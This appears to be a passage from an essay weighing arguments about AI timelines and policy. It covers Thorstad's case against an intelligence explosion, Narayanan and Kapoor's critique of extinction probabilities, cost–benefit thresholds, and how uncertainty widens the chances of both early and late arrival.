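In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than their evidence justifies. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

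Thorstad thinks claims like these need unusually strong evidence, partly because rapid growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

Good ideas also become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, in today's money, produced more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent much more on research. By 2014, each unit of research achieved one-eighteenth as much as it had in 1971.

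Supporters can reply that AI would supply the extra research effort itself. Progress would then speed up only if effort grew faster than difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do. If each doubling is three times as hard as the one before, it takes 1.5 times as long, and ten doublings take about 113 years. If each is only 1.5 times as hard, it takes three-quarters as long, and ten doublings take less than four years.

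This toy model leaves out chips, electricity and experiments that can't be hurried, all of which would support Thorstad's view. But it shows how much depends on a number nobody has measured well. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, AI is already supplying a great deal of research effort, but that doesn't show how quickly the problems are getting harder.

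Thorstad's argument seems to me a good reason not to expect an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker reason to think one very unlikely, since falling research productivity is compatible with both results in the example. AI could also transform society without one, as steam engines did.

### Should governments use the probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine. An insurer can justify the probability of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can justify that of an asteroid impact from physics. AI has never caused an extinction, and no accepted theory exists for calculating the chance, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022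 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among subject experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill with very small probabilities, because the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, barely penalizes mistakes about them. If an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the mistake raises the expected score by less than 0.0001, so the forecaster can overstate every such risk tenfold and still have an excellent score.

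Forecasters reply that people still judge how likely a risk is when they don't give a number. A government that does nothing about a risk is treating it as small, whether or not it says so. Alexander, who defended such probabilities in a 2024 essay, thinks they express more clearly what people mean by words like "unlikely".

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the decision. If a catastrophe would do £10 trillion of damage and a £1 billion measure would halve its probability, the measure is worth taking whenever the catastrophe is more than 0.02% likely. The tournament's two estimates are both far above that, so a government that applied them here wouldn't need to know which is right. If the measure costs £100 billion, the threshold rises to 2%, which falls between the two estimates, and the decision depends on a disagreement that nobody can resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor's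 objection is then very strong, and it would be even stronger if nobody knew whether the measure halved the risk.

Their objection doesn't apply to every forecast about AI. Anyone can check the record of trends in cost and test results, and governments can use these trends as they use population forecasts. Kapoor himself welcomed METR's move to more open-ended tests.

Governments can also plan for a range of outcomes without giving each a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. This range reflects real uncertainty, but governments must still decide how much to spend on preparing for each outcome.

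### Neither far off nor imminent

Not knowing how to do something is weak evidence about how long it will take, particularly when many people are trying. Rutherford dismissed atomic power nine years before the first reactor. People sometimes make a similar mistake about advanced AI when they infer that it must be far away because nobody can predict when it will arrive.

The fact that AI could surprise everyone doesn't mean it will do so soon. Progress can also be slower than expected, as it was for the forecasters who predicted moon bases by 1980. Fye and colleagues found that technologies arrived later than forecast about as often as they arrived earlier.

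Greater uncertainty about when a technology will arrive makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. Suppose a forecaster's middle estimate is 14 years from now. If such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the technology has about a 0.1% chance of arriving within four years and about the same chance of taking more than 50. If they are typically wrong by a factor of three, both chances rise to about 12%. A forecaster who becomes less sure of the date should therefore worry more about the next four years and also take more seriously the possibility that the technology won't arrive for half a century.

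thezvi thinks it would be a clear mistake to give no real weight to superintelligence arriving in 2027 when preparing for the future. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when 2027 passes without superintelligence.
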